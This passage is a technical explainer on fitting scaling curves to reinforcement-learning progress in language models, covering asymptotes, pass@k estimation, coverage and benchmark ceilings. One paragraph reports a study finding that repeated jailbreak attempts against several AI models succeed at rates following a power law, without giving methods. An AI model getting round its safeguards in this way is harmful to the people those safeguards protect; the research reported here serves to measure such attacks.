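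The fitting procedure also prevents any log-sigmoid fit from returning an asymptote above 0.80, whatever the data. Fitting all three parameters at once proved difficult, so the researchers tried every asymptote from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005, combined each with 100 possible midpoints, fitted only B, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error. The value of 0.645 lies well inside the grid, so the limit probably did not produce it. But someone who reuses the procedure on an easier test, where performance would level off at 0.90, will get an asymptote at or near 0.80 unless they widen the grid.

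The successful forecast at 100,000 GPU-hours is also a weaker test than the doubling of compute suggests. With an assumed starting rate of 0.30, the fitted curve rises only from 0.621 at 50,000 GPU-hours to 0.637 at 100,000, and this 1.6-point rise is smaller than the error margin for the asymptote. The result is good evidence against a power law approaching 1.0 and against continued growth at the earlier pace, but it barely distinguishes an asymptote of 0.64 from one of 0.65.

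Most of the study's comparisons between methods used much shorter runs, of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. At 4,000 GPU-hours, the standard recipe has made about 70% of its gain, so an asymptote estimated then depends more on the assumed shape of the curve.

### When small runs favor the wrong method

Methods that lead at low compute can fall behind later, and a log-sigmoid fit can predict this if its asymptote is right. This happens with batch size, the number of answers the model learns from in each update. For a batch size of 512, Khatri and colleagues report an asymptote of 0.605 and a midpoint of 2,818 GPU-hours. For a batch size of 2,048, they report 0.645 and 10,909 GPU-hours. The exponents are similar, 1.77 and 1.70. The table gives the pass rates these parameters imply, again assuming a starting rate of 0.30.

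| GPU-hours | Batch size 512 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.498 | 0.353 |
| 8,000 | 0.563 | 0.428 |
| 16,000 | 0.592 | 0.527 |
| 32,000 | 0.601 | 0.597 |
| 64,000 | 0.604 | 0.629 |

At 4,000 GPU-hours, the small batch leads by more than 14 percentage points, so someone comparing scores then would drop the large batch. The curves cross at about 34,000 GPU-hours, or at about 23,000 if the starting rate was 0.45.

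Khatri and colleagues advise choosing methods for their asymptote first and their efficiency second, which is good advice for a laboratory planning a very long run. But a group with 16,000 GPU-hours in total should choose the small batch, so it is better for groups to compare fitted curves at the compute they plan to use. When two asymptotes are tied within the error margin, the researchers refit both curves with the average asymptote and compare the exponents. They refit because the exponent B and the asymptote A can partly compensate for each other, so a method with an exponent of 2.44 and an asymptote of 0.585 is not necessarily more efficient than one with 1.92 and 0.610.

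A method's effect also depends on the rest of the recipe. For an 8-billion-parameter model, computing the last layer at higher numerical precision raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe, but removing this change from the finished recipe made little difference.

A log-sigmoid cannot predict a collapse, because the curve never falls. One of the recipes in the comparison, based on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used RL method, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. When 10% to 15% of answers hit the length limit, training usually deteriorated and did not recover by itself, so that share is worth plotting next to the pass rate as a warning sign.

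### The case for a straight line

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* argues that researchers should not estimate an asymptote until a run has begun to saturate. The study trained small language models to play chess, with RL on puzzles that have one correct sequence of moves. It covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20 to 680 million parameters. Most of the runs showed no plateau, so the study fitted a log-linear form instead:

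R(C) = R_ref + b · log₁₀(C/C_ref)

R_ref is the pass rate at a chosen reference compute C_ref, and b is the gain for each tenfold increase in compute. These are the fit's only two parameters, and neither describes anything beyond the data.

The line is the tangent to a log-sigmoid at one point. If s is again the share of the gain made so far, the slope of the tangent is

b = B · ln 10 · s · (A − R)

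The slope is greatest at the midpoint and shrinks to zero at both ends. For the standard recipe above, with a starting rate of 0.30, the slope is 34 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute at the midpoint, 12 at 8,000 GPU-hours and 4 at 16,000. A line with the midpoint slope, extended from the midpoint over a tenfold increase, predicts a pass rate of 0.80 at 25,420 GPU-hours, where the log-sigmoid gives 0.606. A log-linear fit avoids guessing the asymptote, but its predictions cannot be trusted far beyond the data.

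Estimating an asymptote can take a lot of compute. In the chess study, only the runs with the smallest model, which had 20 million parameters, trained long enough to saturate. Their ten fitted asymptotes ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were higher for models with lower pretraining loss. Estimating asymptotes for the larger models would have taken roughly ten times as much RL compute per run.

Slopes also become misleading near saturation. On the easiest puzzles, the models with 200 and 680 million parameters were the strongest, but their slopes were low because they soon approached their ceiling. Those low slopes could be misread as evidence that larger models learn more slowly from RL. The researchers therefore compared slopes on harder puzzles that none of the models had mastered, and there the slope rose with the amount of pretraining data. They found a similar pattern when they trained a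 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics.

The study also predicted the results of runs it had left out of the fit, using their model size and amount of pretraining data. When it left out all runs of one size, the typical error was between 1.3 and 1.7 percentage points for the three smaller sizes and 4.8 for the largest. This test doesn't measure how well the first part of a run predicts the rest.

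### Two runs, two different winners

Cheng and colleagues tested how well the log-sigmoid and log-linear curves forecast later scores. They trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B-Base with RL, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 steps, continued both runs to step 350, and compared the new scores with the forecasts. By step 350, the runs had used nearly twice as much compute as in the first 200 steps.

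The test covered three mathematics benchmarks (MATH500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025), one programming benchmark (LiveCodeBench) and one planning benchmark (ACPBench). On the first 200 steps, the log-sigmoid and log-linear forms fit almost equally well. R² on individual benchmarks ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 for the log-sigmoid and from 0.84 to 0.99 for the log-linear form, and the difference on any one benchmark never exceeded 0.04.

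After step 200, the run on mathematics alone followed the log-linear forecast more closely than the log-sigmoid one. The run on mathematics and programming began to saturate, and the log-sigmoid forecast was closer on MATH500, AIME, ACPBench and the average over all benchmarks, where the log-linear forecast overshot by a growing margin. Neither form was reliable for programming and planning, where scores varied more between checkpoints.

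On AIME 2024, the choice of curve changes the forecast considerably for the model trained on both kinds of problem, which scored 46.2% at step 200. The fitted line adds 6.6 percentage points per doubling of compute, which gives about 53% after one more doubling, whereas the fitted log-sigmoid can never exceed 46.6%. The two forecasts are much closer for the model trained on mathematics alone, which scored 33.1%. The line adds 3.9 points per doubling, which gives 37.0%, and the log-sigmoid has a ceiling of 36.1%.

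The fitted asymptotes are hard to trust. Cheng and colleagues made each fit twice, measuring compute once in GPU-hours and once in training steps.

| Training problems | Benchmark | Score at step 200 | Asymptote, GPU-hours | Asymptote, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH500 | 87.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 25.2% | 26.2% | 25.9% |
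| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | 35.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics | ACPBench | 66.1% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Mathematics and programming | MATH500 | 88.3% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| Mathematics and programming | AIME 2024 | 46.2% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics and programming | AIME 2025 | 31.4% | 35.8% | 36.2% |
| Mathematics and programming | LiveCodeBench | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |
| Mathematics and programming | ACPBench | 72.1% | 76.2% | 74.0% |

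Cheng and colleagues warn against reading any of these asymptotes as a long-run ceiling, and three examples show why. On LiveCodeBench, the model trained on mathematics had improved by only six percentage points, yet its fitted asymptote was 100%, the highest value allowed. For the other model on the same benchmark, changing the unit of compute moved the asymptote from 48.5% to 38.0%, even though the scores were identical. One asymptote for AIME 2024 is lower than a score the model had already reached.

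Their theory explains why both forms fit so well. In a simplified model with one training problem, RL gradually moves probability from strategies that cannot solve the problem to ones that can. Over a short enough stretch of training, a log-sigmoid and a log-linear curve both approximate the scores, and the bound on their error shrinks with the square of the stretch's width. Neither form has the smaller error in every case, so the theory gives no general reason to prefer one.

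Because there was only one run for each set of training problems, the form that did better may also have done so by chance. Before saturation, it is safest to fit both forms, report both forecasts and extrapolate no further than about a doubling of compute. An asymptote can be given some trust if it stays about the same when the last few points are removed or the unit of compute is changed. For the 100,000 GPU-hour run, the asymptote of 0.645 stayed about the same when Khatri and colleagues moved the start of the fit, but by then the model had made over 90% of its gain.

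### How laboratories report RL progress

Two large laboratories describe their own RL results as log-linear. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports log-linear growth in pass rate on the training problems and in pass@16, and smooth gains on held-out tasks. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a reasoning model, describes log-linear gains over many thousands of training steps, with curves for AIME 2025, difficult LiveCodeBench problems and a software-engineering benchmark.

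Meta measures compute in steps, but each step tends to take more compute as the model learns to write longer answers. In the runs by Cheng and colleagues, log GPU-hours rose roughly linearly with log steps, so a trend that was log-linear in one was log-linear in the other, but with a different slope. On AIME 2024, the gain per doubling of steps was about 1.4 times the gain per doubling of GPU-hours, so doubling the steps took about 2.6 times as many GPU-hours. A reader who treats steps as compute will underestimate the GPU-hours needed for the next gain.

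The training procedure also changed over the course of the MAI-Thinking-1 curves. Microsoft AI started with a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer and doubled it repeatedly until it reached 128,000. When a run collapsed or a better pretrained model became available, the researchers trained the pretrained model to imitate successful answers from the earlier run and restarted RL from the resulting model. Each of these changes can raise the asymptote. A straight line across the whole climb may therefore consist of several curves that each flatten, and extending it assumes that the researchers will keep finding improvements at the same rate. That assumption may well be reasonable for forecasting a laboratory's progress, but it is a poor one for forecasting a single run that continues unchanged.

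AIME 2025 can no longer measure what the released model gains from more RL. The model, which combines three separately trained specialists, already scores 97.0%, so a straight-line fit with a slope of ten points per tenfold increase in compute would reach 100% after one more doubling. The remaining three points amount to less than one of the benchmark's 30 problems. The score is also uncertain by about a point, since a Microsoft product page gives 95.9% for the same model.

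### Held-out prompts and public benchmarks

Khatri and colleagues drew their held-out problems at random from the same collection as the training problems, which is similar to using held-out loss in pretraining. They argue that public benchmarks may be the wrong place to look for predictable scaling. Their held-out set also has the practical advantage of being larger. A thousand problems give a much smoother curve than the 30 on an AIME, where learning to solve one more problem raises the score by 3.3 points.

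The pass rate on the training problems is a poor outcome metric for scaling fits. A model that sees the same problems several times can memorize answers, and many training programs choose problems according to how well the model is doing. Microsoft AI, for example, trains only on problems that the current model solves in 10% to 80% of attempts, so the average pass rate on those problems cannot exceed 80%, however good the model becomes.

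The pass rate on held-out problems measures whether training still improves performance on problems of the same kind, but not whether the improvement carries over to anything else. In the batch-size experiments, runs with small batches stopped improving on public benchmarks while their held-out pass rate continued to rise, so a fit to the held-out pass rate alone would not have shown this. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that forecasts were more reliable on mathematics, which both models had trained on, than on programming or planning.

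Public benchmarks are also the only common measure across laboratories, since outsiders usually can't run a project's private test set. But benchmark problems circulate online and may end up in the training data. Microsoft AI removed training problems that matched a benchmark problem exactly, shared many short character sequences with one, or had a similar embedding. Randomly splitting one collection into training and test sets requires the same filtering, because near-copies of test problems may remain in the training set.

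The two kinds of test work best together. Researchers can fit the curve to results on the held-out set and measure a few benchmarks at the same checkpoints to see whether the gains transfer. If the benchmarks flatten first, a forecast from the held-out set is no longer much use for predicting performance elsewhere.

### Ceilings that come from the test

A plateau may come from errors in the test rather than a limit of the model. If a share e of the answer keys is wrong, a model that always answers correctly will score only 1 − e. If the wrong keys are spread evenly over easy and hard problems and the model never matches one, the measured pass rate is (1 − e)R, where R is the true pass rate. In the log-sigmoid, A and R₀ are then both multiplied by 1 − e, while B and C_mid stay the same. With 5% of keys wrong, a true asymptote of 0.68 would appear as 0.646.

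Errors in the answer key do not change the ranking of methods, but they distort any estimate of how good the model can become. They matter most near the top of the scale, where a few wrong keys can account for all the remaining failures. They cannot explain most of the gap in the study by Khatri and colleagues. A larger model, Llama-4 Scout, had a fitted asymptote of 0.710 on the same kind of held-out problems, compared with 0.610 for the smaller one, so the smaller model's plateau must have other causes too.

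Microsoft AI screens its training data for faulty answer keys by looking at problems that its strongest solver rarely gets right. A judge model compares the solver's most common answer with the official one, shown in random order, and the researchers drop the problem if the judge prefers the solver's answer. This is a sensible filter for training data, where losing some good problems does little harm. On a test set, it could inflate scores by removing hard problems where the judge preferred the solver's persuasive but wrong answer. For a test set, people should check the flagged problems before deleting them.

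Length limits create another ceiling. An answer that reaches the limit before stating its result usually counts as wrong, so if 7% of attempts end that way, the pass rate cannot exceed 93%. Unlike the ceiling set by faulty keys, this one can move during training, because models often write longer answers as RL continues. Khatri and colleagues reduced the problem by interrupting long reasoning with an instruction to give a final answer. When they raised the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the asymptote rose from 0.610 to 0.645, a difference larger than their error margin. The midpoint moved from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours, so the longer limit helped only in long runs.

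That experiment changed the limit in training, which affects what the model learns. The limit used for scoring can easily be changed afterwards. Cheng and colleagues scored one of their models on AIME 2024 at 46.2% with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and at 44.4% with half that limit and a slightly higher sampling temperature, which makes the choice of words more random. If the curve plateaus, a fitter can rescore a few saved checkpoints with a longer limit. If the late checkpoints gain more than the early ones, the limit was flattening the curve.

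## Fitting pass@k

A pass rate depends only on the average chance of success across the problems. For k > 1, pass@k, the average probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, also depends on how much that chance varies from problem to problem. Pass@1 can therefore rise while pass@256 falls in the same training run.

### Estimating pass@k from n attempts

The obvious way to measure pass@k is to make k attempts at every problem and count the problems with at least one success. This is noisy, because each problem then scores either 0 or 1. Researchers instead make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and compute for each problem

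pass@k = 1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

where choose(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, 56 of the 120 groups contain only failures, so the estimate is 0.53. The benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

Chen and colleagues introduced this formula in 2021 to evaluate models that write code. It is unbiased because every group is a fair sample of k independent attempts. Replacing p with the observed success rate, c/n, in 1 − (1 − p)^k looks simpler but gives values that are too low on average. For a problem with p = 0.01 and 100 attempts, this shortcut averages 0.47 at k = 100, while the true value is 0.63.

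An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise, so n should be well above k. When n equals k, there is only one group, and the estimate is 0 or 1 again. For the same problem at k = 100, the standard error is 0.48 with 100 attempts and 0.12 with 1,000. On a benchmark of 30 such problems, the extra attempts reduce the standard error of the average from 9 percentage points to 2.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does not follow this rule. It compared models before and after RL and set n to the largest k on each curve, usually 128, 256 or 1,024. The last point on each curve is therefore the noisiest, and the paper's argument relies on that end of the curve. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the RL model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. If each of the four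 differences were equally likely to favor either model, all four would favor the same model one time in eight. The argument is stronger than this example because the same pattern appeared on many benchmarks.

### The same average with a different spread

A benchmark's pass@k is 1 minus the average of (1 − p)^k over its problems, where p is the probability that a single sample solves the problem. For a given average p, pass@k is highest when all problems are equally hard. If every problem has p = 0.1, pass@64 is almost 1. If a tenth of the problems have p = 1 and the rest have p = 0, pass@1 and pass@64 are both 0.1.

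RL tends to increase the spread of success rates across problems. Yue and colleagues plotted the success rates of individual problems on Minerva, a benchmark of science and mathematics questions. They found that RL increased both the number of problems with rates near 1 and the number at exactly 0, and reduced the number with rates such as 0.1 or 0.2.

In an exaggerated hypothetical example, every problem has p = 0.1 before RL. After RL, 40% of the problems have p = 0.9 and 60% have p = 0.001.

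| k | pass@k before RL | pass@k after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 64 | about 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 1,024 | about 1.00 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |

The curves cross between k = 4 and k = 5. Training more than tripled pass@1 but cut pass@64 by more than half, so fits to the two metrics would lead to opposite conclusions about whether training improved performance. The last row shows that the model can still solve the harder problems, because a success rate of 0.001 is enough given many attempts. Converting pass@1 into pass@64 requires the success rate of each problem, so researchers should store n and c for every problem at every checkpoint. Anyone can then compute pass@k for any k up to n.

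### Why the failure rate follows a power law in k

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, made up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and found that success kept rising over the whole range. Pythia-160M, a very small model, solved 0.27% of a set of competition mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. For most models and tasks, the results roughly followed

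−log(pass@k) ≈ A · k^(−b)

where A and b are constants. The two figures for Pythia-160M imply an exponent b of about 0.26, so each tenfold increase in attempts cut −log(pass@k) by a little under half. The fit was less exact than pretraining scaling laws, and it was poor for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

A power law is surprising here because, on any single problem, the probability that every attempt fails drops exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this exponential drop on individual problems and showed that the power law comes from averaging over problems of different difficulty. The argument has four steps:

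1. For a problem with success probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.01 this is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.
2. The benchmark's failure rate, 1 − pass@k, is the average of these probabilities. Once pass@k is close to 1, −log(pass@k) is almost the same number.
3. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk), which is nearly zero unless p is about 1/k or smaller. Only the hardest problems still contribute.
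4. Suppose that near p = 0 the density of problems is a · p^(b−1). The failure rate is then the integral of a · p^(b−1) · e^(−pk) over p. Substituting z = pk turns this into a · Γ(b) · k^(−b), where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number once b is known.

The fourth step follows a derivation in *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions. If −log(pass@k) follows a power law with exponent b at large k, then the density of success rates p near zero must be proportional to p^(b−1). The power law therefore appears exactly when the success rates have a power-law tail near zero.

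With b = 0.3, for example, half as many problems have p below 0.0001 as below 0.001. Ten times as many attempts can solve problems with a tenth of the success rate, so about half of the failures remain. The chance of failing any one problem falls exponentially once k passes 1/p, but there are always harder problems left.

Schaeffer and colleagues also analyzed repeated attempts to jailbreak AI models (get around their safeguards). The success of these attacks followed a power law for several leading models, but for Llama 3 8B it rose faster than any power law. This exception supports the explanation above, because every prompt in the test broke that model within the permitted number of attempts, so its distribution had no tail of nearly impossible prompts.

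A real benchmark has a finite number of problems, so the power law can hold only over a limited range of k. Once k is far above 1/p for the hardest problem, where p is the chance of solving it in one attempt, the failure rate falls exponentially with k. A problem with a wrong answer key can instead keep pass@k below 1 indefinitely. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved all but one of 128 school mathematics problems within 10,000 attempts, and the official answer to the remaining one was wrong.

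The theorem also suggests a way to estimate the exponent with less compute. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success counts of individual problems and calculate pass@k from it, instead of fitting a line to measured values of pass@k. The share of problems with no successes helps determine the shape of the distribution's tail. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of the line fit's. The method can extend a curve beyond k = n, but the result then depends on the distribution's assumed shape at success rates too low to measure. Item response models describe the same variation across problems by estimating a difficulty for each one.

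### How the choice of k changes a fit

The choice of k determines which problems most affect the fit. If training raises a problem's success rate from 0.4 to 0.8, the problem's contribution to pass@1 rises by 0.4, but its contribution to pass@100 hardly changes. If training raises the success rate from 0.001 to 0.01, the contribution to pass@1 rises by only 0.009, but the contribution to pass@100 rises from 0.10 to 0.63.

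Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured how much this matters for a fitted curve. They tested checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and fitted

−log(pass@k) = E + D / C^α

where C is pretraining compute and E, D and α are fitted separately for each k. E is the part that no amount of compute removes. At k = 1 it was about 2, which puts a ceiling of about 14% on the pass rate. By k = 100 it was practically zero, so the ceiling had disappeared. The exponent α rose from 0.12 at k = 1 to 0.38 at k = 10,000. A tenfold increase in compute therefore removes 24% of the remaining reducible part at k = 1 and 58% at k = 10,000.

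In Brown and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeded on at least 75% of its attempts at 84 of 128 GSM8K problems. Its overall pass rate was therefore at least 49%, so the 14% ceiling is not a property of the benchmark. A fitted asymptote depends on k as well as on the models, so a plateau in pass@1 is not evidence of a plateau in pass@100.

A larger k did not make forecasts easier. Schaeffer and colleagues predicted the score of the Pythia checkpoint trained with the most compute from checkpoints trained with less. At k = 1 and k = 100, reliable forecasts needed checkpoints with at least a hundredth of the target's compute, and the error settled at about 10% of −log(pass@k). At k = 10,000, they needed checkpoints with at least about a thirtieth of the target's compute, and the relative error was larger, partly because −log(pass@k) is tiny when almost every problem is solved. If pass@k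 is 0.98, a 50% error in −log(pass@k) changes pass@k by only about one percentage point. These results concern pretraining, and fits to RL compute may behave differently.

The right k for deployment depends on how the answer will be selected. Brown and colleagues found that the share of competition mathematics problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved at least once rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When they used majority voting or a reward model to pick a single answer, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Without a way to check each answer, a forecast of pass@10,000 would have been useless to someone who needed one correct answer. On real software issues, where unit tests can check each attempt, 250 attempts raised the share solved by a DeepSeek model from 15.9% to 56%.

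pass@k also assumes that every problem gets the same number of attempts. A team with many problems and one shared budget can do better by dropping each problem once it is solved. Meir and colleagues propose measuring the number of different problems solved for a given total number of attempts. They prove that the best policy, when attempts are independent, is to try each unsolved problem once, then go round again. If the supply of problems is practically unlimited, the number solved per attempt under this policy is simply pass@1. Even a team that can check every answer may therefore want to forecast pass@1 if it has more problems than it can work through.

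### Coverage before and after RL

Researchers often call pass@k at large k "coverage", because it is the share of problems a model can solve at least once. Several studies have examined whether RL expands coverage or only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

Yue and colleagues found that RL usually narrows the range of problems a model can solve. They compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at a k in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Brown and colleagues found that the pass@k curves of models from one family have roughly the same shape on a logarithmic axis and differ mainly by a horizontal shift. Curves that differ only by a shift never cross, so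 these crossings mean that RL changed the spread of success rates, not just the average.

The most useful results for a scaling fit come from one run by Yue and colleagues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested three checkpoints on 821 held-out problems of the same kind and on MATH500, a separate benchmark.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out, pass@1 | Held-out, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@256 |
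|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

On the held-out curves, more than four-fifths of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while most of the loss in pass@256 came later. A fit to the first 150 steps would have shown a large gain in pass@1 and almost no loss in pass@256, and on MATH500 it would even have shown coverage rising.

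The size of the effect also depends on the training method and the sampling settings. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms on the same held-out problems. Three finished with a pass@256 equal to or slightly above the base model's. A penalty for moving away from the starting model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. The RL models also wrote less varied answers. Raising the sampling temperature until their output was as varied as the base model's recovered only a little of the lost coverage. A series of pass@k measurements should therefore use the same temperature throughout, with at least one checkpoint also tested at other temperatures.

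Other studies have found that RL broadens coverage. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that unusually long RL runs expanded coverage. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that *ProRL* also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. *ProRL* suggested that earlier experiments had missed the expansion because they covered too few kinds of task and stopped too soon. The run in the table does not support the second explanation, since its coverage fell further the longer it lasted, but it was a single run on mathematics alone.

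Cheng and colleagues found that training usually lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics, but that training on mathematics raised it by half on the planning task BoxNet, where the base model rarely succeeded. The direction depended on the training data and the base model as well as the benchmark. On a set of competitive programming problems, coverage rose in one run and fell in another from the same base model, and the only difference was that one run's training data also included programming problems. On AIME 2025, the same mathematics training moved the coverage of a Qwen model and a Gemma model in opposite directions.

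Their explanation is that RL changes how often a model chooses each strategy, and that pass@N depends mainly on problems whose success rate is around 1/N. They prove a sufficient condition for each outcome. For N = 1,024 and a fifth of the problems, the conditions are as follows:

- Coverage falls by more than 10 percentage points if RL removes every workable strategy on at least a fifth of the problems, and if the base model's success rate was below about 0.3% on no more than a twentieth.
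- Coverage rises by more than 5 points if the base model's success rate was below about 0.024% on at least a fifth of the problems, and if it is below about 0.3% after RL on no more than a twentieth.

The proof assumes that training has converged and that a model always carries out a workable strategy correctly, so these numbers are not forecasts for a real run, but they help explain the conflicting results. When the base model already solves nearly everything within 1,024 attempts, coverage can fall much further than it can rise. When the base model rarely succeeds, RL can enable it to solve many more problems.

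A change in coverage is also weak evidence about new abilities. A model that solves a problem with probability p = 0.0001 per attempt will fail all of 1,024 attempts about 90% of the time, so RL can appear to create a skill when it has only made a rare one more common. When Cheng and colleagues compared solutions to 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL, but 12.7% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of those strategies may have been too rare to show up in only 16 answers. Yue and colleagues' conclusion that the base model already contains all the RL model's reasoning also rests partly on a small sample, since one of their main tests used answers to just two problems.

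The most prominent use of pass@k in a laboratory's own scaling plot is Meta's plot for Muse Spark, which shows log-linear growth in pass@1 and pass@16. Meta concludes that RL made the model more reliable without reducing the diversity of its reasoning. The plot is good evidence that coverage at k = 16 did not shrink on the problems shown, but those were training problems, and Meta reports only accuracy on the held-out tasks. In Yue and colleagues' comparisons, the pass@k curves of the base and RL-trained models often crossed at a k well above 16, so Muse Spark could have lost coverage at k = 256 without the plot showing it.

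### When the metric decides how to train

The choice of k can also change which training set-up looks best. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind the BoxNet result, examines how to divide a fixed RL budget, measured as the total number of attempts the model makes in training. This total is the number of problems per batch times attempts per problem times updates to the model, so more attempts per problem means fewer updates or smaller batches.

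The trained models were scored at k = 4 with two metrics, best@4 and worst@4. best@4 is the same as pass@4. worst@4 is the share of problems on which all four attempts are correct, so it measures reliability. For a problem with success probability p, worst@k is p^k, and its unbiased estimate from n attempts, c of them correct, is choose(c, k) / choose(n, k). In the hypothetical crossing example, RL raises worst@4 from 0.0001 to 0.26, although it lowers pass@64.

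On problems that the base model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts, worst@4 peaked at more training attempts per problem than best@4 did. On hard problems, which the base model solved in at most about 6% of attempts, best@4 peaked at more attempts per problem because these helped the model find rare solutions, while worst@4 peaked with fewer attempts and more updates. The two metrics conflicted most clearly on problems that the base model had never solved in 128 attempts, where more training attempts per problem raised best@k but lowered worst@k and the average reward.

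Two laboratories with the same model, problems and budget could therefore reach opposite recommendations and both be right. A laboratory that wants a model to find proofs for a proof checker to verify should tune for pass@k, while one that sells an assistant for routine tasks should tune for the average or worst@k. The study made this comparison only at k = 4, and the differences may be larger at the values of k where other researchers have seen curves cross.

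### Lucky guesses at large k

A large k rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. A language model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and grading usually checks only the final answer.

Wen and colleagues argue that such successes explain why base models seem to catch up. They propose CoT-Pass@K, named for the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The metric uses the same estimator, but c counts only attempts in which both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with an RL-trained version. With ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the RL model and in places overtook it, as in Yue and colleagues' study. With the stricter metric, the RL model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to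 1,024. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data had been collected.

The effect was less clear on other benchmarks. On MATH500 and another set of competition problems, the base model soon found properly reasoned solutions too, and on Minerva the RL model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute the Minerva result to the RL model having trained on mathematics with whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics questions and free-form answers.

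The new metric also reintroduces a judge and the problems that automatic checking avoids. An 8-billion-parameter language model graded each solution's reasoning several times, and Wen and colleagues report results under three rules, which require at least one approval, a majority, or all. The judge's errors can favor either model. Suppose it wrongly approves 5% of faulty solutions. If a model reaches the right answer to a problem through 20 faulty solutions, there is a 64% chance that the judge approves at least one, which helps the model that guesses more. Wrong rejections hurt a model with only one valid solution in 1,024 attempts far more than a model with hundreds. The RL model's lead under all three rules is reassuring, but a judge tends to make the same mistakes when it grades a solution again, and the main comparison covers only one pair of models.

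Human checks suggest that guessing is not the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues read the correct responses to GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model solved 25 such problems, with at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The RL model also solved 25, with at least one valid chain for 23. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could occasionally get right without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. Among the hardest of these, the base model had valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge clearly, and the RL model for four of six. The samples are small, and GSM8K is much easier than AIME 2025, so these checks do not rule out Wen and colleagues' explanation for the hardest benchmarks.

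Programming offers a better test, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing there. But unit tests can also be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues, had tests that could give different results for the same solution. If a faulty solution passes such a test 1% of the time, 250 faulty attempts have a 92% chance of producing at least one false success. Removing those problems barely changed Brown and colleagues' results, but the check is worth repeating for any fit at large k. Researchers need only rerun the tests on the successful attempts and read the solutions to problems with the lowest success rates, where a single false success changes the score most.

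## Transforming bounded scores before fitting

If a pass rate of 40% rises by 20 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, a straight line reaches 100% after three increases and an impossible 120% after four. A transform avoids this by replacing the score with a function of the score that has no upper limit. Researchers fit the line to the transformed scores, then convert its predictions back to the original scale. The choice of function matters because a straight line under each transform implies a different pattern of progress in the original score.

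### Three scales and the progress each one assumes

Let p be the score, between 0 and 1, and C the compute. The three usual transforms give these straight lines in log C, with natural logarithms:

Logit: log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b log C

Negative log accuracy: log(−log p) = a − b log C

Log error: log(1 − p) = a − b log C

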